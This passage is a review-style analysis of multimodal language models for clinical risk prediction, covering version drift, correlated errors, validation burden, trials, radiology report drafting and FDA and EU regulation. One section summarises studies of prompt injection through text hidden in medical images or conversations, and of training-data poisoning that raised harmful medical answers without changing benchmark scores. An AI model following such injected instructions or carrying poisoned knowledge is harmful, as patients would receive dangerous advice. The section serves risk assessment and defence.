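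Medical studies also show changes between versions, although they rarely report negative flips.

- Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, had GPT-4 decide from 1,046 telephone interviews whether trial participants had died, gone to hospital or had surgery. Its agreement with experts, sensitivity and specificity differed significantly between September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025.
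- *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making* put 12 thyroid cases to chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to the guidelines and others were further away.

Chatbots' answers also vary from day to day without any update, so some of the thyroid changes may be random. These models are old, but a model's name is a poor guide to which version a hospital is using. Zhang (2026) points out in *Same Name, Moving Target* that "GPT-4" covered several versions. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

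Sharing one model makes this worse because an update reaches every task at once. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of harming any given task. If it affects ten tasks independently, the chance that it harms at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. For a risk score, the AUROC may not show the harm, because an update can worsen calibration without changing how patients are ranked.

Detecting the affected patients in advance is difficult. Sheng and Lu tested signals such as the model's confidence and the distance between the two versions' outputs, and the most useful signal depended on the task and the pair of versions. They suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, but that requires a hospital to keep both versions running.

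### Different models, the same mistakes

Asking a second model can catch errors only if that model makes different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on general multiple-choice questions, using 71 models from one leaderboard and 349 from another. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the second, where questions had up to ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

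Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed, so the problem may grow as models improve. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes that it would have made itself. Many of the medical studies that count mirages and other errors use a language model as the judge.

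The closest clinical counterpart, *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic and nearly all with images. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 doctors checked the grades. The systems passed 21% of the time, and all seven failed the same 11 cases, compared with about six expected if each had failed independently at its own rate.

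On average, two systems both passed or both failed a case 74.4% of the time, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. That gap is modest, and some of it must come from cases that are hard for anyone. The wrong answers were more alike, with a majority of the systems choosing the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. No system expressed doubt on any case that it failed.

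These numbers are a poor guide to everyday error rates. The doctors picked cases they expected to mislead a model, six scenarios appear twice in different formats, and no doctors took the test for comparison. The team may also sell evaluations on the cases it keeps secret. Several of these systems now have newer versions, but nobody has published their scores on this set.

Neither study involves predicted risks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer, because it compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The consequences for averaging are easy to calculate. If k forecasts have errors of equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the error of their average is

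$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)$$

Averaging three forecasts reduces the variance from σ² to 0.47σ² when ρ = 0.2. When ρ = 0.77, it only falls to 0.85σ², so the second and third models add very little.

The contrast with people may be exaggerated. If the error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), an event nobody could have foreseen gives all forecasters an error in the same direction, however independently they work. The human figures come from other research and may contain less of this shared error.

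For a hospital, the overlap between the model's errors and its own doctors' errors matters more. Suppose a doctor and a model each miss 10% of fractures. If their misses are independent, 1% of fractures go undetected, but if they miss the same ones, 10% do, and the model catches nothing the doctor missed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that mammogram lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. It also reports that current standards for publishing clinical AI studies do not require researchers to measure this overlap.

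None of these studies tests whether one model makes related errors on different tasks for the same patient, but the design makes such errors likely. PRISM gives its backbone the same eight vectors to represent the current heart tracing, whatever the question. If the encoder misses an abnormal rhythm, the predictions of death, readmission and heart failure all lack that information. A doctor might then mistake three reassuring scores for independent evidence.

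### Hidden instructions, false training data and patient records

A text backbone follows instructions and processes images and text in one sequence. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, February 2025) showed that text hidden in a medical image can change what a model reports about that image. Models released since then may resist better. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in surgery.

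The risk extends beyond images. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. Malicious instructions changed the advice in 94.4% of trials. They succeeded in 91.7% of trials of the most dangerous scenarios, which included the use of drugs such as thalidomide in pregnancy.

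A fusion model for one task is safer in this respect because it cannot follow written instructions and outputs only a number, though someone could still tamper with its input. A shared model that also reads incoming referrals and drafts letters has more places where hostile text can enter and more ways to do damage.

False information can also enter earlier, through the training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summarises in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They replaced part of a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to raise the rate of harmful answers by 4.8%, and scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The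 team's filter, which checks statements against a database of medical facts, caught 91.9% of the harmful statements, and 81.3% of the statements it flagged were harmful.

The experiment measured harmful text, not wrong risk scores, and training on a hospital's own outcomes might correct some of the damage. But most hospitals will start from one of a few open models whose training data they cannot inspect. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review from October 2026, warns that corrupted models look the same as sound ones in standard tests. Every clinical task that shares a corrupted model inherits the problem.

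A model can also reproduce its training data, which is a serious problem when the data are patient records. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that general language models leak more when they are larger and when text is repeated in training. Clinical models can leak too, but most tests have assumed that the attacker already has part of the patient's note, so they don't establish how much someone without any of it could extract. For models trained on coded records instead of text, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) describes even the definition of memorisation as an open problem.

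Training one model on many tasks could raise this risk, because the same record may appear once for every question about it. But UniPACT's loss covers only the words "Yes" and "No", so the model is never trained to reproduce the record. Adding a task such as writing discharge summaries would remove that protection. This reasoning is based on how the losses work, and none of the studies above tests it on a multimodal risk model.

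### What a hospital would have to check

If a model accepts four modalities (notes, laboratory values, X-rays and heart tracings) and any of them may be missing, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations with at least one present. A hospital using the model for ten tasks would have 15 × 10 = 150 combinations of inputs and tasks to check.

The suggested minimum for a calibration check is 4,000 patients when 5% of them have the outcome. The same patients can be used for all ten tasks, but each of the 15 combinations of inputs needs its own 4,000, or 60,000 in total. Checking men and women separately doubles this to 120,000, more than all the intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. Real patients are also spread unevenly across the combinations, so the rarest would never reach 4,000. Hiding some patients' X-rays would not properly fill the gaps, because patients who had an X-ray differ from those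 who did not.

Ten separate models that each accept all four modalities also have 150 task-input combinations. The total drops only if the models use fewer inputs. If each uses two modalities, there are three combinations per task and 30 in total. Two modalities may be enough for some tasks.

If the readmission model needs an update, a hospital with separate models rechecks 15 combinations, while one with a shared backbone rechecks 150. A hospital that updates everything once a year does the same amount of rechecking either way.

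Defenders of sharing can reply that separate models can also be badly wrong, as NICE Framingham was when it overestimated cardiovascular risk, and that nobody watches them closely. Ten predictors may come from ten teams that each fill in missing values differently, and a small validation team would struggle to keep track of them all. Separate models may also make correlated errors if their developers trained them on the same patients.

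The saved effort is a good answer to the claim that sharing is uniquely dangerous, but only if the hospital uses it for checking. No study here follows a shared model and a set of separate ones at the same hospital to see which causes more undetected errors. If one of ten separate models breaks, the other nine still work, whereas a broken shared backbone may cause errors in all ten tasks on the same day. Staff are more likely to notice that than a slow decline in one score.

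A hospital can get most of the benefit at lower risk by keeping a fixed version of the backbone and a separate set of LoRA matrices for each task. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, a multicentre study, recommends freezing the version and re-evaluating before any upgrade, because newer models did better on average but not reliably. Before switching, the hospital could run both versions on the same past patients and count, for each task, how many cross an alert threshold in the wrong direction. It would also have to retrain the LoRA matrices and any projector, since they fit only the old backbone. Freezing is easy with an open model on the hospital's own computers, but freezing a commercial model depends on how long the company keeps the old version available. If the model is an approved medical device, the regulator's rules on changes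 also apply.

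## Prospective studies, clinical use and regulation

In a prospective study, the model makes predictions for patients as they arrive, before anyone knows their outcomes. The input therefore can't contain diagnosis codes or blood results recorded after the prediction, as it can in retrospective tests. But a prospective test of accuracy doesn't show that patients benefit. To learn that, researchers have to randomly choose which patients' doctors see the predictions, then compare the two groups of patients.

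### Chest X-rays and the need for a ventilator

In *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction*, Xiaolei Lu and Shamim Nemati asked whether chest X-rays help to predict which intensive care patients will need a ventilator within 24 hours. Their system is a fusion model and contains no language model. One network turns the patient's vital signs, laboratory values, drugs and earlier illnesses into a vector h_e. A pretrained X-ray encoder and a small projection network produce a second vector of the same length, h_c. A gate g then mixes the two:

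$$g = \sigma(W[h_e; h_c] + b), \qquad h = (1-g)\,h_e + g\,h_c$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If g is 0.1, the mixture h takes 90% of its content from the record and 10% from the X-ray. The model calculates a new g for each prediction, so the X-ray can count heavily for one patient and very little for another.

The team developed the model on 17,167 hospital encounters at the University of California San Diego and first tested it on 4,292 others from the same period, 2016 to 2023. The AUROC was 0.711 with the X-ray alone, 0.757 with the record alone, 0.776 with attention-based fusion of the two and 0.833 with the gated method. Adding X-rays to the record therefore raised the AUROC by 0.019 with attention-based fusion and by 0.076 with gated fusion, so testing only the first method would have suggested that X-rays barely help. The choice of fusion method may partly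 explain why X-rays added nothing to the medical-event model of Liu and colleagues.

The prospective part ran from October 2024 to May 2025 in two medical intensive care units. Lu and Nemati asked the physicians whether each patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They tested the gated model with two X-ray encoders, REMEDIS and MedInsight, against Vent.io, an established model that uses only the patient's record.

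| Predictor | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | – | 0.214 | 0.961 | 0.250 |
| Vent.io, record only | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.368 | 0.139 |
| Gated fusion, REMEDIS | 0.860 | 0.391 | 0.831 | 0.243 |
| Gated fusion, MedInsight | 0.858 | 0.304 | 0.910 | 0.318 |

The gain in AUROC is large but rests on few patients. The physicians made 247 assessments, and 14 of these patients went on to need a ventilator. The models' sensitivities can't come from the same 14, because 0.391 doesn't correspond to a whole number of patients out of 14. All three sensitivities fit a group of 23, as 9, 17 and 7 patients. The remaining columns imply about 166 patients who did not need a ventilator, compared with 233 for the physicians. The paper says that it matched the predictions in time and does not explain the discrepancy, so the physicians and the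 models were probably scored on different sets of cases.

With 23 events, an AUROC of 0.86 is uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction, and one of 0.752 by about 0.12. Because all the models scored the same patients, the difference between them is more certain than those ranges suggest. X-rays probably helped, though the size of the gain is unclear.

Lu and Nemati had set each model's alarm threshold on earlier data to catch about 60% of the patients who needed a ventilator. On the new patients, Vent.io caught 74% and the fusion models only 39% and 30%. The fusion models ranked patients better, but the thresholds no longer caught the intended share. With the REMEDIS version instead of Vent.io, a ward would have had about 28 false alarms rather than 105, but would have missed 14 rather than 6 of the 23 patients who needed a ventilator.

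The paper also states that the fusion models were much more sensitive than the physicians. The fairest comparison is with the MedInsight version, because its specificity is closest to the physicians'. It caught 7 of 23 patients and the physicians caught 3 of 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. Physicians also influence the outcome they are predicting. If a doctor expects a patient to get worse and prevents it by starting oxygen support early, the prediction counts as a false alarm.

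### A risk score that changed nothing

A model can predict well on new patients and still have no effect on their care. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of PRIMA-AI, a trial of the tree-based model for kidney transplant failure. Fine-tuned language models had only narrowly beaten this model on past records. The trial randomised 76 patients in Berlin whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. Doctors could open a risk estimate for the next year in the hospital's record system for 36 of the patients, and the other 40 received usual care.

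The main outcome was whether patients remembered talking with their doctor, within 12 months, about what to do if the transplant failed. In the risk-score group 39% did, compared with 40% in the control group. The trial found no significant difference in any other outcome either. Three patients lost their transplant in the risk-score group and seven in the control group (p = 0.32).

The model performed well, with an AUROC of 0.923 across all 76 patients, although this estimate is imprecise because only ten of them lost the transplant. But the doctors seldom looked at the score. In a survey afterwards, one physician reported using it at every visit and the rest at 0 to 30% of visits. The score was in a separate tab, and the system sent no alert when a patient's risk was high. Several doctors also saw no need for it, presumably because they already knew that these patients were at high risk.

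The trial was also small. Its protocol, *Investigating the Impact of AI on Shared Decision-Making in Post-Kidney Transplant Care*, planned for 122 patients. The team had expected 10 to 15% of the control group to have the conversation, but 40% did. With 76 patients, the score's true effect on the share who had the conversation could be anything from a drop of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 20. PRIMA-AI therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a risk score that doctors use. It does suggest that a language model with an AUROC one point higher, shown in the same tab, would have made no difference.

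For comparison, a Swedish breast screening trial of AI built only to read mammograms included about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, found that radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. Of these outcomes, cancers that appeared between screenings matter most to patients. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant even in a trial this large.

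### Drafted radiology reports

The most advanced use of generative models in live care is drafting radiology reports. The model writes a report from the image, and a radiologist corrects and signs it. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 11,980 X-ray readings at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago for which radiologists had a draft. They documented these 15.5% more efficiently than readings without one. Other radiologists rated the accuracy and writing of the finished reports and found no change. The team also used the system on 97,651 X-rays to flag collapsed lungs that needed treatment, which it did quickly and accurately.

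This was a cohort study, so the readings with and without drafts may have differed in other ways. Average accuracy can also stay the same when drafts cause a few new errors and prevent a similar number of others.

Smaller studies report very different time savings. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists each reported 50 old X-rays twice, once with suggestions from a vision-language model. Writing time fell by 7.8%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It fell by 18% on complex reports, and by up to 27% for radiologists who accepted most of the suggestions. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release from November, reports a 49% time saving in a pilot study and states that the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.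 It doesn't give the number of false findings, which matters because a model can include more of the missed abnormalities by listing more findings.

Study design can also inflate the time savings. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, eight radiologists worked first without AI and then, four weeks later, with AI that sorted their worklist by urgency and drafted reports. Any time saved in such a study could come from the sorting, the drafts or practice.

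Unedited AI drafts are close to radiologists' reports in quality but slightly worse. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a study in which readers gave 8,580 ratings to each kind of chest X-ray report. They accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. They found false findings in 11.3% of the AI's reports and 9.7% of the radiologists', and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%. The readers rejected more than a quarter of the radiologists' reports, so these figures partly reflect disagreement among radiologists.

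Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten models that draft reports, told Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, that they are weak at measuring and precisely locating findings and still invent some. She also worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. This worry is reasonable because radiologists save more time when they accept more suggestions.

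None of these studies asked a model to predict a patient's risk. Drafting reports is easier to supervise than predicting risk, because a radiologist can check a doubtful sentence against the image, while a doctor has no comparable way to check a predicted 12% risk of death.

### What is cleared and what is in use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices, including software, companies may sell. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in the months after August 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The FDA had therefore not authorised any multimodal language model that produces free text.

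Some products use the same kind of encoder. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September the FDA cleared a system built on a foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks. The product only detects and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, a fixed kind of output that the FDA knows how to test.

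Several drafting tools have a lesser status, the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives a company more frequent contact with the agency and a faster review but no permission to sell. Cognita, owned by the radiology group Radiology Partners, received the designation in March 2026, Aidoc announced one in June, and Harrison.ai followed in November. Nearly 1,300 products have the designation, according to Palmer's article, and 16% of designated products have reached the market, according to Harrison.ai's release.

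Hospitals can use these tools before authorisation in research that an ethics board has approved. Palmer reports that practices belonging to Radiology Partners and customers of Aidoc were doing this by June 2026. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut planned to try Aidoc's tool in its emergency departments and intensive care units. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a multimodal language model trained on about six million pairs of images and reports, and states that the model is not a medical device and has no clearance for clinical use.

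### When software counts as a device

The FDA regulates software only if it is a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. Most multimodal models do not qualify. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), exempt software must not process or analyse a medical image, or a pattern or signal from a device that records signals. An electrocardiogram is such a signal. A company selling UniPACT, PRISM or any model with an X-ray encoder for use on patients would therefore be selling a device.

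A model that receives only text can meet this condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a case that the FDA added in January 2026, in which software turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnosis. The agency may choose not to enforce its device rules for this software if a clinician is involved and the software does not analyse the image itself.

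The choice between a projector and text serialisation therefore has legal consequences. MedGemma might be exempt from review when it receives the radiologist's report but need authorisation when it receives the X-ray. This gives developers a reason unrelated to accuracy to prefer text. Having a second model describe the X-ray first would presumably not avoid the rule, because that model analyses the image.

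Taking only text as input does not guarantee the exemption either, because the statute also requires that a clinician be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. A list of guideline criteria easily meets this requirement. A risk calculated from the logits of "Yes" and "No" looks much harder to review, and a written explanation from the same model might not describe how it arrived at the number.

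MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as currently outside the FDA's remit, but the American College of Radiology (ACR) notes that online AI services that interpret medical images for consumers generally fall within it. The difference depends on what the seller offers the product for. A hospital doctor who pastes a patient's record into a general chatbot and asks for the risk of death is using a product that no regulator has examined for that purpose.

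### One stated purpose and a model with many

A manufacturer states the intended use of its device, and the FDA judges whether the evidence supports that use. This process works well for software that analyzes mammograms. FDA slides on generative devices list two difficulties with applying it to them. Open-ended inputs and outputs make the intended use hard to define, and the device maker often did not build the foundation model.

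Companies have so far dealt with the first difficulty by claiming less than the model can do. Aidoc's tool drafts reports, but its breakthrough designation covers detecting and describing four life-threatening findings. Similarly, the maker of a risk predictor might claim only that it estimates the probability of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, for adults in intensive care who have a recent chest X-ray. A question to the same model about readmission would then fall outside the claim, however good the answer. The maker would have to validate each added claim, and this work multiplies with every task and every combination of inputs.

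In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on a broader approach, set out in its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The document is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal powers it would need. It starts from a problem with the agency's usual method of testing a device on a representative sample of inputs. For generative devices, "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

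The first proposal ranks devices on two scales. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, gives the steps of the first as non-directive output, output that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and full autonomy. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A predicted risk of death displayed beside a patient's name might count as non-directive, while the instruction "move to intensive care" would not, even if the hospital gives that instruction whenever the risk passes a fixed threshold. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained how the two scales relate to its three existing risk classes, or how much evidence each combination of levels would require.

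The second proposal borrows from the training of doctors, who take examinations and then work under supervision. A device would first be tested on standard benchmarks and then undergo what the agency calls clinical confirmation. The options include tests on past patient data, a prospective study, and shadow deployment, in which the model runs on data from incoming patients without affecting their care.

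Benchmarks are weak evidence for multimodal models, because a device can score highly without using the image. The FDA could ask developers to rerun each benchmark with the images removed or swapped. Shadow deployment suits risk prediction much better than benchmarks. In the ventilator study, it would have shown, before any patient depended on the thresholds, that they no longer fitted.

### Changes after approval

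A device maker can agree with the FDA on future changes to a device through a predetermined change control plan. The plan names the changes, describes the tests each must pass, and assesses the risks. The maker can then make the changes without a new application. According to Covington, the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them.

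Such a plan would suit some of the maintenance that a clinical risk model needs. For example, a manufacturer could commit to refitting the two parameters of Platt scaling every year on local outcomes, and to using the new values only if the calibration slope on later patients is between 0.9 and 1.1. The plan is harder to write when another company owns the text backbone and can replace it at any time, because nobody can specify tests for every way a new version might differ.

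According to Covington, the FDA says the device maker must evaluate the finished device, whatever model it contains. The agency asks which contracts and technical controls would let a maker detect that a supplier has changed the model. It also suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could then reference. This would help little if the developer of the strongest model chose not to file.

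The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts that it will, because in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to do so even where its guidance allows it.

Risk models are harder to monitor than drafting tools because, as in old records, treatment changes the outcomes. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of death, and 12 die instead of 20 because doctors act on the alerts. If the maker then recalibrates the model to 12%, similar patients may fall below the alert threshold, lose the extra care and die at the old rate. A hospital can avoid this by recording what staff did after each alert, or by withholding alerts from a random sample of patients, which would need ethical justification.

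### Europe and the World Health Organization

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices, on top of the existing device regulations. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm Freshfields explains that the new deadline is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring.

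A multimodal risk model sold as a medical device therefore has until August 2028 to comply. The Act also lists the triage of emergency patients among its uses, so a triage tool that is not a medical device would have to comply by the earlier date.

The EU's device regulations already apply to such models, so the postponement does not leave them unregulated. Manufacturers had hoped for an exemption from the double set of rules, but the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) of MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, notes that they did not get one. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device regulations the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). That proposal could still change what applies in 2028.

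In January 2024, the World Health Organization published non-binding guidance for governments on large multimodal models. Its recommendations include compulsory audits by independent third parties once a model is in wide use, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. For a risk model, this would mean publishing calibration for each group of patients.

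### Who answers for a wrong risk

Drafting tools rely on the radiologist who signs the report to catch errors, and Harrison.ai's release stresses that the radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report. Studies of drafting suggest that this review works on average, but a doctor's review is a weaker safeguard for risk prediction. A doctor can notice that a patient looks sicker than a predicted risk of 5% suggests, but can't tell that a predicted risk of 15% should have been 25%. Detecting that error takes outcomes from more patients than any one doctor sees.

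An organisation therefore has to be responsible for calibration. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, and that in her experience this is "not always happening". She also expects hospitals to vet the tools. In practice, vendors and hospitals depend on each other, because the vendor can correct the model but the hospital holds the records of who died. A prediction of one-year risk also takes a year to check. If the purchase contract doesn't say who compares the predictions with those records, and how often, nobody is responsible for doing it.
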